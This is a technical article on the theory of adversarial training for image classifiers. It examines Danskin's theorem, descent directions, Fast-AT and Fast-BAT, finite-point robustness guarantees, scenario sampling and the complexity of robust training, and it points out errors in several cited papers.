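Danskin's formula takes a maximum over all the best perturbations. Mądry and colleagues (2017) derived a corollary that needs only one: if δ̄ is any maximizer and ∇_w ℓ(w, δ̄) is not zero, a step along minus this gradient lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to this corollary, which had seemed to justify adversarial training whether or not several perturbations tie for the maximum. In the counterexample, the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

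Two tied perturbations are enough to show the problem. Suppose their loss gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step along −(1, 2) lowers the first loss at rate 5 but changes the second at rate

−(1, 2) · (1, −2) = −1 + 4 = 3.

The worst-case loss therefore rises at rate 3. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses at rate 1.

The mistake in the proof is a sign error. Mądry and colleagues set h equal to the gradient at δ̄, use Danskin's formula to show that the worst-case loss rises along h, and conclude that it falls along −h. This inference is valid for a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink and rise in both directions, as |w| does at zero. The same inference appears in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021), which concerns weighted votes of classifiers rather than adversarial examples.

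The corollary holds at almost every setting of the weights, because the worst-case loss has an ordinary gradient there. But training tends to push the weights towards ties, because it lowers the highest loss until another is equally high. Near-ties also cause problems when steps have a finite size. If the second loss in the example starts 0.01 below the first, any step along −(1, 2) with a learning rate above about 0.0033 raises the maximum.

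The damage may not last, however. Suppose the two losses are exactly w₁ + 2w₂ and w₁ − 2w₂, and training starts at (0, 0) with learning rate t. The first step goes to (−t, −2t) and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 3t. The second loss is now higher, so the next step follows its gradient to (−2t, 0), where the worst-case loss is −2t. Two steps along (−1, 0) would have reached the same point.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at any one maximizer is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function and never goes above it. In convex problems, a small enough step in the direction opposite a subgradient brings the weights closer to any given point with a lower loss, though the step may raise the loss. Neural network losses are not convex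 in the weights, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Danskin's descent direction

As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's descent direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which describes the method for text classifiers, explains that the steepest descent direction depends on every maximizer in the ball, of which there may be infinitely many. DDi therefore approximates this direction with M of them.

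Let g₁, …, g_M be the loss gradients with respect to the weights at the M points. The method looks for non-negative coefficients α₁, …, α_M that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient

p = α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M

as short as possible, and then moves the weights along −p. With the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), equal coefficients give p = (1, 0), so the step goes along (−1, 0).

If p is not zero, this step lowers the loss at all M points. If some gradient g_i satisfied g_i · p < ‖p‖², shifting a little of the weighting towards g_i would make p shorter, which contradicts the choice of p. So every g_i · p is at least ‖p‖², and every loss falls at least that fast. If p is zero, no direction lowers all M losses at once.

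The guarantee covers only the points in the set. If a third tied perturbation had the gradient (−1, 4) and the attack missed it, the step along (−1, 0) would raise the loss at that perturbation at rate 1. With all three points in the set, the method would step along (−0.3, −0.1), which lowers all three losses.

Latorre and colleagues also report that ordinary PGD training still does better than DDi on networks that combine ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and batch normalization, which rescales values within each batch. They say that current theory cannot explain this. The result suggests that failing to find an exact descent direction does not hold back PGD training on the networks people use in practice.

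### Attacks that miss the worst point

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attacker finds a true maximizer, which PGD generally doesn't. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, although training works well in practice.

Mądry and colleagues address this by applying Danskin's theorem to a smaller region within the ball. PGD ends at a local maximum, so its point is the worst one in some such region. They argue that if the point is a misclassified input, a training step reduces the loss there and so makes progress. That is true, but it doesn't require the theorem, because a small gradient step always lowers the loss at the point where training computed a nonzero gradient. The step also doesn't control the loss in the rest of the ball.

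*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks. The extended theorem still requires at least one exact maximizer, and a poor attack can leave training with no direction to move in. Suppose the loss is wδ² with w = 1 and |δ| ≤ 1. The worst perturbations are 1 and −1, and at either one the gradient with respect to w is 1. An attack that starts at δ = 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. The gradient with respect to w is also zero there, so training stops as well. Starting the attack at a random δ avoids this particular problem.

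### Fast-AT as a linearized bilevel problem

K-step PGD training, as Mądry and colleagues practise it, runs K attack steps before each weight update. Fast-AT, which Wong and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes only one, from a random start z:

δ = Π( z + α · sign(∇_δ ℓ(w, z)) ).

It then updates the weights with the direct term. Zhang and colleagues show that this δ is the exact solution of a simpler lower-level problem, which is to minimize

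s · (δ − z) + (1/(2α)) ‖δ − z‖²

over the ball, where s = sign(∇_δ a(w, z)) and a = −ℓ. Completing the square turns this into the squared distance between δ and z − αs, up to a scale factor and a constant. The minimizer is therefore the point of the ball closest to z − αs, which is what the projection Π returns.

The interpretation is correct, but any projected step of this kind minimizes some linear function plus a squared distance, so it does not show that the problem Fast-AT solves is useful. Zhang and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether the resulting weight updates reduce the upper-level objective enough.

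The second term also vanishes for Fast-AT, but for a different reason than in Danskin's theorem. The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, and the start z does not depend on the weights, so a small weight change usually leaves δ unchanged. This is true even at pixels where the loss still has a slope. Many pixels are in this position, since about 37% stop short of their limits with the recommended step of α = 1.25ε and a start drawn uniformly from the ball. The same argument applies to K-step PGD with sign steps and a start that is independent of the weights.

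A zero derivative offers little reassurance here because it doesn't account for jumps in the perturbation. When a weight change flips a sign, the perturbation jumps, and the loss at the attacker's point can jump too. The true worst-case loss never jumps, because a maximum over a fixed ball changes continuously with the weights.

### Fast-BAT's closed-form response

Fast-BAT removes the sign and uses the gradient itself:

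δ* = Π( z − (1/λ) ∇_δ a(w, z) ).

Its implicit gradient follows pixel by pixel. A pixel that the projection has clipped to its limit does not respond to a small weight change. Any other pixel moves by −1/λ times the change in the corresponding entry of ∇_δ a. If H is the diagonal matrix with 1 for each unclipped pixel and 0 for each clipped one, then

Jᵀ = −(1/λ) ∇²_wδ a · H,

where ∇²_wδ a contains the second derivatives of a, taken once with respect to a weight and once with respect to a pixel. The weight update is

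w ← w − α₁ ∇_w ℓ + (α₂/λ) ∇²_wδ a · H ∇_δ ℓ.

Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from the conditions for a constrained optimum, because the projection has kinks where a pixel just reaches its limit. Elsewhere, the chain rule gives the same formula.

The derivation of Fast-BAT also assumes that the attacker's objective has no curvature with respect to the pixels, on the grounds that ReLU networks are roughly piecewise linear. The problem as stated doesn't need this assumption, because the linear approximation has no curvature and all the curvature comes from the penalty, which contributes exactly λ for each pixel. A version of Fast-BAT that computes the network's own curvature took about a third longer to train and reached almost the same accuracy.

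The approximations that matter concern where the formula takes its derivatives. It evaluates the second derivatives at δ*, but the attacker's step uses the gradient at z. The formula also ignores that z depends on the weights in the default version, which obtains z by taking one gradient step.

When a = −ℓ, the extra term has a simpler meaning. For fixed δ* and H, ∇²_wδ ℓ · H ∇_δ ℓ is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of ½‖H ∇_δ ℓ‖². Fast-BAT therefore performs ordinary descent on the loss plus a penalty on the slope of the loss at the unclipped pixels. Zhang and colleagues set α₂/λ = 0.1α₁, so each update is a gradient step on

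ℓ + 0.05 ‖H ∇_δ ℓ‖².

They present the method as free of explicit robustness regularization, but a penalty on input slopes is a regularizer in all but name.

By the chain rule, the full derivative requires α₂ = α₁. At ε = 8/255, however, Zhang and colleagues use λ = 255/5000, or 0.051, which makes α₂ about 0.005α₁, so the experiments give the attacker's response about half a percent of its proper weight. The convergence proof in their appendix uses the same step size for both terms, so it does not cover the update used in the experiments. Any benefit of Fast-BAT is therefore better evidence for a small slope penalty than for following the bilevel gradient.

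### LeGo-BiO and finite differences

Fast-BAT requires a formula for the attacker's objective. Qiu and colleagues consider a defender without one, for instance because an outside program generates the attacks and returns only the perturbations. Their method, LeGo-BiO, estimates the attacker's response by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the attack.

Let u be the previous weights and w the current ones. For each weight j, the method forms a vector w̃ that equals u except that weight j has its current value. If δ̄ is the perturbation that the attack returns, the estimated derivative for weight j is

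∂ℓ/∂w_j + [ (δ̄(u) − δ̄(w̃)) / (u_j − w_j) ] · ∇_δ ℓ,

with the derivatives of ℓ evaluated at w̃ and δ̄(w̃). The bracket estimates one column of J. In the earlier example with δ* = w, moving from u = 0.4 to w = 0.5 changes the perturbation from 0.4 to 0.5. The bracket is therefore 1, and the estimate is the correct −1.5.

A full sweep needs one attack at u and one more for each weight. Changing all the weights at once would take much less computation, but it would show only their combined effect on the perturbation, not how much each contributed. A full sweep is manageable when the upper level has few variables. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues choose the relative weights of two groups of training data for a language model, which requires three responses per sweep. For PreActResNet-18, a full sweep requires 11,172,171 attacks.

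Qiu and colleagues report results for this network on CIFAR-10, but their description of the experiment omits the running time and the number of weights they queried at each step. They suggest querying a small random subset of the weights in large networks, but acknowledge that this would need a separate convergence analysis.

Even the analysis of the full sweep doesn't fit adversarial training well. The proof relies on the attacker's objective having zero slope at the best response, which is false when the perturbation is at the edge of the ball. It also assumes that the response changes smoothly with the weights, but if the attack uses sign steps, most small weight changes leave the perturbation unchanged and a few make a pixel jump. With a step size of 2/255, a flipped sign moves a pixel by up to 4/255, and dividing that by a weight change of one millionth gives an estimated derivative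 of about 16,000. The convergence bound also includes the mean squared error of the attacker's responses multiplied by the number of weights.

A more basic objection to the CIFAR-10 experiment is that the attacker maximizes the same cross-entropy that the defender minimizes. If the attack were exact and its best response unique and smooth, the term these queries estimate would be zero by Danskin's theorem.

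### Gradient passes per training step

A gradient pass is one forward and one backward run through the network for a batch of images. The compute needed for a weight update depends on the number of attack steps K, the number of adversarial points M in DDi and the number of weights d.

| Method | Passes to find perturbations | Passes to update the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-step PGD | K | 1 | K + 1 |
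| Fast-AT | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast-BAT | 2 | 1, plus a second-derivative product | 3, plus the product |
| DDi | MK | M | M(K + 1) |
| LeGo-BiO, full sweep | (d + 1)K | d | (d + 1)K + d |

Fast-BAT uses one pass to find z and another to find δ*. A third pass gives the loss gradients with respect to both the weights and the pixels. The second-derivative product requires differentiating through a gradient, which takes more computation than an ordinary pass but avoids storing the full matrix. DDi also has to find its M coefficients, a small problem compared with running the network. With ten classes, Robey and colleagues' margin attack runs nine searches, for a total of 9K + 1 passes.

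With seven attack steps, PGD training takes 8 gradient passes per update, while a full LeGo-BiO sweep takes about 89 million. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, Fast-AT took 23.1 seconds to go through the CIFAR-10 training data once, or about 0.03 seconds per gradient pass on a batch of 128 images. At that speed, the sweep would take about a month.

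## When finitely many adversarial points are enough

Training on a fixed list of adversarial points avoids repeating the attack after every weight change, as bilevel training does. Zhao and Kronqvist prove that a finite list can in principle make a network ε-robust, but their proof needs repairs, and for images it requires a list far too long to write down. In some cases an explicit formula or a random sample can replace the list.

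### From every point in the ball to a finite list

Let ŵ be the weights of an already trained network and S the set of training examples it classifies correctly. The robust fine-tuning problem, numbered (1) in Zhao and Kronqvist's paper, is

minimize ‖w − ŵ‖₂² over w,

subject to C(x′; w) = y_n for every x′ in B(x_n) and every n in S,

where C(x′; w) is the class that the network returns for x′. The objective selects the smallest weight change, measured by the sum of squares. Since each clean image lies in its own ball, the constraint also preserves the network's correct answers, and the problem needs no separate condition on the training loss.

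The adversary-correction problem, numbered (6), replaces the balls with M listed points x̃₁, …, x̃_M, whose correct labels are y₁, …, y_M:

minimize ‖w − ŵ‖₂² over w,

subject to f_{y_i}(x̃_i; w) ≥ f_j(x̃_i; w) + δ for every listed point i and every class j ≠ y_i,

and ℓ(w) ≤ ℓ(ŵ),

where ℓ(w) is now the loss over the whole training set. The symbol δ stood for a perturbation in earlier sections. Here it is the margin that each listed point must have, and Zhao and Kronqvist suggest 0.00001.

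The first constraint compares scores directly because "return the class with the highest score" is an awkward condition for an optimizer. It requires a margin of at least δ rather than just a positive one. With a strict inequality, the problem might have no solution, because the weights could keep approaching the boundary without being allowed to reach it. The second constraint protects the rest of the training data from damage by a correction aimed at a few points, but only on average. Unlike problem (1), problem (6) allows the network to lose a correct answer on one clean image if the loss falls enough on others.

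With 50 listed points and ten classes, problem (6) has 451 constraints. If no weights satisfy them all, Zhao and Kronqvist suggest letting the training loss rise slightly. They want a network that satisfies the constraints, and they regard the objective mainly as a guide for the search, since a small weight change has no direct connection with performance.

### The covering argument

Zhao and Kronqvist's Theorem 1 states that there is a finite set of adversarial points for which any optimal solution of problem (6), if one exists, also satisfies the constraints of problem (1). The proof assumes that each score is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that changing every pixel by at most r changes the score by at most Lr. The proof, with one correction to the radius, is as follows.

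1. At a listed point x̃, the correct class leads every other class by at least δ.
2. At a point within distance r of x̃, the correct class's score is at most Lr lower and any rival's score at most Lr higher. The lead is therefore at least δ − 2Lr.
3. This is positive whenever r is below δ/(2L), so the network classifies a small box around x̃ correctly.
4. Each perturbation ball is itself a box of finite size, so a grid of finitely many small boxes covers it.
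5. There are finitely many training examples. Listing the center of every small box for every example therefore protects all the balls.

Zhao and Kronqvist give the safe radius as at least δ/L, which accounts for a change in only one of the two scores. Suppose the correct class's score is δ − Lt and its rival's is Lt, where t is the distance from the listed point. The correct class leads by δ at t = 0, ties with its rival at t = δ/(2L), and trails by δ at t = δ/L. The theorem still holds with a radius of δ/(2L) because the list stays finite. But halving the radius doubles the number of boxes for each pixel, which multiplies the total by about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

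### Choosing the points before the weights

L has to hold for every weight vector the optimizer might return, because the list is chosen before the weights, and the weights determine how steeply the scores change. If L describes only the original network, the corrected network may have steeper scores, which would shrink the safe boxes and open gaps between them. A finer list would then lead to new weights, which might again have steeper scores.

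Bounding the weights solves this, and Zhao and Kronqvist remark that weights are bounded in practice, for instance by ±10^6. Problem (6) doesn't include such a bound, so the theorem needs it as an extra constraint. The resulting L can be very large. In a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden ReLU units, where every weight can be as large as 10^6, changing all the pixels by r can change each hidden unit by 784 × 10^6 × r and a score by 100 × 10^6 times that amount. So L is 7.84 × 10^16, and with δ = 0.00001 the safe radius is about 6 × 10^−23.

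The objective can also bound the distance from ŵ to the optimal solution. Suppose some weight vector w° satisfies the loss constraint and has a margin of at least δ throughout every ball. Then w° satisfies the constraints of problem (6) for any list drawn from the balls, so the optimal solution can't be farther from ŵ than w° is. A single finite L therefore covers the optimal solutions for all such lists. But nobody knows in advance whether w° exists or how far it is from ŵ.

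### Correct points also belong on the list

Adversarial points are misclassified by definition, but the grid in the proof also contains points that the network currently classifies correctly, and the list must include those too.

A one-dimensional example shows why. The clean example is at t = 0, the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, and the margin at t is

0.9 − |t − w|,

which a network with two ReLU units can compute. The trained weight is ŵ = −0.2, so the network is correct between −1.1 and 0.7, and its adversarial points lie between 0.7 and 1. Suppose the list contains all of them. The smallest change that corrects them moves w to just above 0.1, and the network is now correct from about −0.8 to 1. It therefore misclassifies t = −1, which it used to get right. The loss constraint doesn't prevent this, because the margin at the clean example has risen from 0.7 to 0.8.

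So the theorem is false if the list may contain only adversarial points. Allowing any point from the balls repairs it. Adding t = −1 to the list would require w to be below −0.1 as well as above 0.1, so problem (6) would correctly have no solution. Searching the ball again after the first correction would also reveal the new failure.

The corrected network in this example is also more robust in one sense but not in another. Zhao and Kronqvist measure robustness at a data point by the share of the surrounding ball's volume that the network classifies correctly. That share rises here from 0.85 to 0.90, so the corrected network is strictly more robust by their definition, but an attacker who can reach any point in the ball still succeeds.

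The theorem also depends on the proviso "if one exists." Problem (1) may have a solution even when problem (6) with a full grid has none, because every robust network might have a margin below δ somewhere or a higher training loss than the original. In that case the theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to any network.

### Counting the points

Along one coordinate the ball has width 2ε and a safe box has width 2r, so ε/r boxes are enough, rounded up to a whole number. Over d coordinates the grid needs

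⌈ε/r⌉^d

points. When ε/r is a whole number, no other arrangement does better, because the small boxes need at least as much total volume as the ball.

In their MNIST experiments, Zhao and Kronqvist use ε = 0.1. With r = 0.00001, the grid has 10,000 positions per pixel, or 10^3136 points per image. Covering all 60,000 training images adds about five to the exponent. Even this count assumes that L is just under 0.5 when δ is 0.00001. With the safe radius from the large-weights example, the count is about 10^16,617.

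Listing every valid digital image in the ball would be shorter. At ε = 0.1, each pixel can move by up to 25 brightness steps in either direction, which gives at most 51 values per pixel and about 10^1339 images. That list is finite without any argument about Lipschitz constants, so the theorem adds something only when inputs can vary continuously.

A larger required margin changes the count dramatically. If r is at least ε, the box around the clean image already contains the whole ball, so the clean image alone is enough. The condition is

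m(x_n, y_n; w) > 2Lε.

With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a clean margin above 0.1 guarantees correct classification throughout the ball. One constraint with a margin just above 0.1 can therefore replace 10^3136 constraints with a margin of 0.00001.

No case between these extremes is useful. Once r is even slightly smaller than ε, a small box can contain only one corner of the ball. The ball has 2^784 corners, so the list grows from one point to at least 10^236. The difficulty with the clean-image condition is keeping L small. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the network is no more robust.

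Zhao and Kronqvist accept that a full guarantee may need an intractable number of points. They argue that a partial improvement needs far fewer, because if the network misclassifies most of a ball, covering even a small part of it helps. But the theorem barely supports this. With r = 0.00001, each safe box fills one part in 10^3136 of the ball, so 50 boxes cover practically nothing. For 50 corrected points to make a network measurably more robust, the correction must carry over to regions vastly larger than the boxes, and experiments would have to show whether it does.

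### The corners of a linear classifier's ball

For a linear classifier, a finite list of points can be exact without any Lipschitz constant. The classifier's signed score is lowest at a corner of the ball, so a positive score at all 2^d corners guarantees a positive score throughout the ball. For 784 pixels, the list has about 10^236 points.

No shorter list works for every linear classifier. If a list omits a corner, one can choose weights of +1 and −1 that make the score lowest in the ball at that corner, then adjust the constant b until the score is just below zero there but still positive at every listed point. This classifier passes every test on the list but fails at the missing corner.

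A fixed list has to include every corner because the weights might have any sign pattern, but an attacker who already knows the weights needs only the corner that matches that pattern.

The defender doesn't need a list here either, because the explicit inequality y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁ replaces it. An optimizer that accepts only linear constraints can use an extra variable u_i for the size of each weight and require

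−u_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i and y(w·x + b) ≥ δ + ε Σ u_i.

For one image with 784 pixels, this makes 1,569 inequalities.

Checking the corners is not enough for a network with hidden units. Suppose the margin on the interval from −1 to 1 is |t − 0.5| − 0.1. The margin is 1.4 at t = −1 and 0.4 at both t = 1 and the clean input t = 0, but it is −0.1 at t = 0.5, so the network misclassifies that point.

### Why a short list can still give the right solution

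The list can be much shorter than the corner count if it only has to produce the optimal solution, rather than work for every weight vector. In the linear version of problem (1), the classifier needs a margin of at least δ throughout every ball. This problem has 785 unknowns (784 weights and the constant b), and its constraints are linear in them. If it has a solution, at most 785 of the constraints are enough to determine it. This is because the constraints that hold with equality at the optimum must together balance the objective's pull towards ŵ, and by Carathéodory's theorem at most 785 of them are needed to do so.

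A well-chosen set of 785 points would be enough for the entire training set, but the right choice depends on the solution. This is a good reason to add points in rounds as the weights change.

This count depends on convexity, which deep networks lack. Suppose we want the smallest weight w ≥ 0 that satisfies ten constraints, each excluding one of the intervals [0, 1), [1, 2), ..., [9, 10). The solution is w = 10, and dropping any one constraint changes it. The solution to a problem with one unknown can therefore depend on ten constraints, or on any larger number.

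### Random sampling

The scenario approach chooses the list at random and bounds how likely the solution is to violate a constraint that wasn't drawn. Suppose we have a convex problem with D unknowns and k randomly drawn constraints, and we draw one more. At most D of the k + 1 constraints determine the solution, and the last one is no more likely than any other to be among them, so the average probability that it changes the solution is at most D/(k + 1).

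Markov's inequality turns this average into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw, the solution violates a new random constraint with probability at most ψ, provided that

k ≥ D/(ψξ) − 1.

A sharper bound requires only

k ≥ (2/ψ)(D + log(1/ξ)).

*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) uses both bounds but prints the second with ψ and ξ exchanged. That version can't be right in general. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as every random draw from the interval between 0 and 1. For ψ = 0.000001 and ξ = 0.5, the printed formula gives about 60 draws. The chance that the largest of 60 draws comes within a millionth of 1 is about 0.006%, but the bound is supposed to guarantee 50%.

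For the linear MNIST problem, with D = 785, ψ = 1% and ξ = one in a million, about 160,000 randomly perturbed images are enough according to the correct formula. This number is manageable and doesn't depend on the size of the balls or the training set.

But this guarantee is much weaker than robustness. For example, a linear classifier might have 784 weights, all +1 or −1, and give an image a signed score of 10. At ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 78.4, so the classifier gets the image wrong. A uniformly random perturbation changes the score by only about 1.6 (one standard deviation), because most of the pixel changes cancel, and it causes an error about three times in ten billion. A sample of 160,000 would almost certainly contain no failure, while an attacker could find one by reading the signs of the weights. The guarantee also depends strongly on the sampling distribution,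 since drawing random corners instead raises the failure rate to about 0.015%.

The bounds also don't apply to the weights of a deep network, because they require that at most D constraints determine the solution. The interval example shows that this need not hold for non-convex problems.

### Sampling hidden units instead of perturbations

Bai and colleagues get around the lack of convexity for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They apply the scenario approach to the hidden units and handle the perturbations exactly.

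Such a network outputs Σ α_j max(0, x·u_j), where u_j and α_j are the input and output weights of hidden unit j. Training it is a non-convex problem, but Pilanci and Ergen showed earlier that the problem has a convex equivalent if the network is wide enough. Each hidden unit is active on some training examples and inactive on the others. Once this activation pattern is fixed, the unit's output on each example is linear in its weights. The convex problem therefore includes separate linear functions for every possible pattern, each constrained to produce that pattern.

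The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. For 40 points in two dimensions, the upper bound is already 11,239. Bai and colleagues therefore draw a random subset of patterns. They justify this using the dual problem, which has one unknown for each training example and one constraint for each possible hidden unit. The dual is convex and semi-infinite, so the scenario bounds apply, with D equal to the number of examples plus one. These bounds guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, one more random pattern has at most a probability ψ of lowering the training loss.

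As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't directly limit the gap to the true optimum, since a rare pattern could lower the loss considerably. The guarantee can also be weak. In a test with 40 points, they tried up to 2,048 patterns and found little improvement beyond 128. For 128 patterns, their bound gives ψξ = 0.318. If ψ and ξ are equal, each is about 0.56, so the theorem gives only 44% confidence that another pattern has at most a 56% chance of helping, which does little to explain the good result in the test.

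For adversarial training, they add the condition that no hidden unit may switch between active and inactive inside any training ball. For a unit with input weights v this means

|x_n·v| ≥ ε‖v‖₁ for every training example n,

which is the linear robustness condition again. With no switching, the whole network is linear within each ball, and the worst perturbation is a corner that one can read off the signs of the combined weights. The loss here is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × output), where y is +1 or −1. The worst perturbation lowers y × output by ε times the sum of the absolute combined weights. Substituting this into the loss removes the attacker and leaves a convex problem with finitely many constraints.

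The solution gives an exact worst-case loss for every training example, and a loss below 1 proves that the network classifies the whole ball correctly. The optimal value is only an upper bound on the original min-max problem's, because the condition excludes networks whose units switch inside a ball. This exclusion can be severe, since the boundary where a unit switches must avoid the balls of all the training images. If no boundary fits between them, every unit that contributes to the output is active on all the balls, and the network is no more flexible on them than a linear classifier. Bai and colleagues tested the adversarial version on 600 photographs of birds and ships, each reduced to 147 values.

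*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) tries to handle larger problems by replacing the constraints with penalties, so that standard gradient methods can train the network. It reports negligible violations when training starts from zero weights. But a penalty doesn't enforce the constraints, and this penalty combines two hidden units before checking them, so slack in one unit can offset a violation in the other. Proving robustness would require checking each unit separately after training.

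### A distribution over perturbations

Another replacement for the infinite set is a probability distribution over the ball. In their 2021 work on semi-infinite learning, Robey and colleagues start from the constraints ℓ(w; x′, y) ≤ t. Lagrangian duality gives each constraint a multiplier, which measures how strongly that constraint affects the optimum. With a constraint at every point in the ball, the multipliers form a probability density λ, and the worst-case loss becomes

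the supremum over densities λ of ∫ λ(x′) ℓ(w; x′, y) dx′.

The equality holds because the average loss can't exceed the highest loss, and concentrating the density close enough to the worst point brings the average arbitrarily close to that maximum.

Robey and colleagues go further and give a formula for an optimal density,

λ*(x′) = max(0, (ℓ(w; x′, y) − μ)/γ), with γ > 0,

where μ is a loss threshold and γ makes the density integrate to 1. They conclude that solving the robust problem doesn't require finding worst-case perturbations. This goes too far. Suppose the loss is t on the interval from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.5 the formula gives an average loss of 0.67, and with γ = 0.005 it gives 0.97. The average approaches the true maximum of 1 as γ shrinks, but no density reaches it, because every density puts some weight on lower losses. Only a loss that stays at its maximum over a region of positive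 volume would be an exception.

Robey and colleagues also note that γ corresponds to a limit on the density's L² norm, which suggests that the formula gives the best density among those that are not too concentrated. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey problems of this kind, in which the decision-maker prepares for the worst distribution in a chosen set. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, the worst average loss equals the worst-case loss. Restricting the set can only lower the worst average loss, so training against the restricted set, like PGD training, minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

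The practical algorithm uses an even less concentrated density, proportional to the loss itself, which can be almost uniform for images. Suppose the loss is 80 at the clean image and changes by 1 per unit change in each of 784 pixels. At ε = 0.1, the highest loss in the ball is 158.4, but the average under this density is only 80.03, so exact sampling would be hardly more damaging than random noise.

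The algorithm samples only approximately, however. It takes a few gradient steps that raise the logarithm of the loss and adds random noise whose size depends on a temperature. At temperature zero, the sign-based version is the ordinary PGD step, since the logarithm of a positive loss has a gradient with the same signs as the loss's own. In practice the method is therefore a noisy form of PGD, and it searches for new perturbations whenever the weights change.

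Robey and colleagues also constrain the clean loss, much as problem (6) does. They minimize the average worst-case loss subject to the average clean loss staying below a chosen level ρ. A multiplier ν weights the clean loss during training, rising while that loss is above ρ and falling once it drops below, so nobody has to fix the trade-off in advance.

For this constrained problem, Robey and colleagues prove a result about new data, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover. If the training set is large enough, the optimal value computed from it is close to the true one, and at least one solution nearly satisfies the clean-loss limit on new images. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough and that both the attacker's and the defender's problems are solved exactly. It also assumes that average worst-case losses on the training set approach those on new data. They describe this last assumption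 as supported by growing evidence for deep networks, though not established.

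## Computational complexity, and adding points until none is violated

A list of points that guarantees robustness for any weights training might produce is too long to write down. Building a list in rounds, adding only points that the current network misclassifies, can keep it much shorter. Each round requires finding such a point, then finding weights that classify every point found so far correctly. Both tasks can be very hard in the worst case.

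### NP and Σ2^P

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. Attacking a classifier is such a problem. With C(x; w) again for the network's answer, it asks whether

there exists x′ in B(x) such that C(x′; w) ≠ C(x; w).

The adversarial point is the proof, and checking it takes one run of the network, though finding it may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

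Training a robust classifier asks whether

there exist weights w such that, for every x′ in B(x), C(x′; w) = C(x; w).

Checking a set of weights now means ruling out every adversarial point, so the weights are no longer a proof that anyone can check quickly. Problems of this form, "there exists x such that for all y a condition holds", make up the class Σ2^P. It contains NP and is probably larger. Even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly probably could not solve the hardest problems in Σ2^P in polynomial time.

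Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. They also prove that finding weights that make the classifier robust on even one input is Σ2^P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in Σ2^P. Proving that a given ball contains no adversarial point is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for "no" answers.

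### Logic puzzles inside a network

The first proof turns a logical formula into a classifier. For the formula "a or b, but not both", the clean input is (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.5. The two coordinates represent a and b, and a value above 0.5 means "true" while any other value means "false". ReLU units can compute "and", "or" and "not" on these values, so a ReLU network can return class 0 at the clean input and, everywhere else, class 1 exactly when the formula is true. The point (1, 0) makes this formula true, so it is an adversarial point. If a formula is never true, the ε-ball contains no adversarial point. An algorithm that could always decide whether an adversarial point exists could therefore decide whether any given formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

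The ball here covers the whole range of each input, but a small ball would do just as well, because the network only has to tell whether a coordinate is above its starting value. The proof does need inputs of fixed precision, as digital images have, since a ReLU network can make a sharp step from 0 to 1 only across a gap between permitted values. (The printed formula for "or" returns 1 even when both inputs are 0. Subtracting 1 inside the step function repairs it.)

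*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) gives the same kind of result for finding the largest loss over a box, and credits it essentially to Katz and colleagues. The inner maximization of the min-max problem is therefore also NP-hard.

The second proof divides the formula's variables between the weights and the inputs. Suppose the network returns class 1 when "w and a" is true. Setting w = 0 makes the network robust, because no value of a can then make the formula true. If the formula is "w or a, but not both", neither value of w makes the network robust, because the attacker can always make the formula true by setting a to the opposite of w.

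Only some of the network's numbers play the part of w in this construction. The rest encode the formula and stay fixed, and a separate test accepts only weights that are 0 or 1. These restrictions matter a great deal. In an ordinary network with freely adjustable weights, making the classifier robust on one input is trivial, because zero weights give the same answer everywhere. The theorem therefore applies to robust training with an arbitrary rule about which weights are acceptable, and the rule can supply much of the difficulty. (The printed definition asks for weights that are robust *if* they are valid, which any invalid weights satisfy. The proofs use the intended condition, that the weights are valid *and* robust.)

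### What a finite list makes easier

With M listed points in place of the ball, the requirement becomes

there exist weights w such that C(x̃_i; w) = y_i for i = 1, …, M.

The finite problem has no "for all" condition, so checking a set of weights takes M runs of the network, plus one run per training example if the problem limits the training loss. If the weights have fixed precision, deciding whether an acceptable weight change of a given size exists is therefore in NP.

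According to *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020), researchers have known for decades that finding weights that minimize the training loss is NP-hard. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimizing the squared error of a single ReLU unit is NP-hard, even if an approximate minimum is enough.

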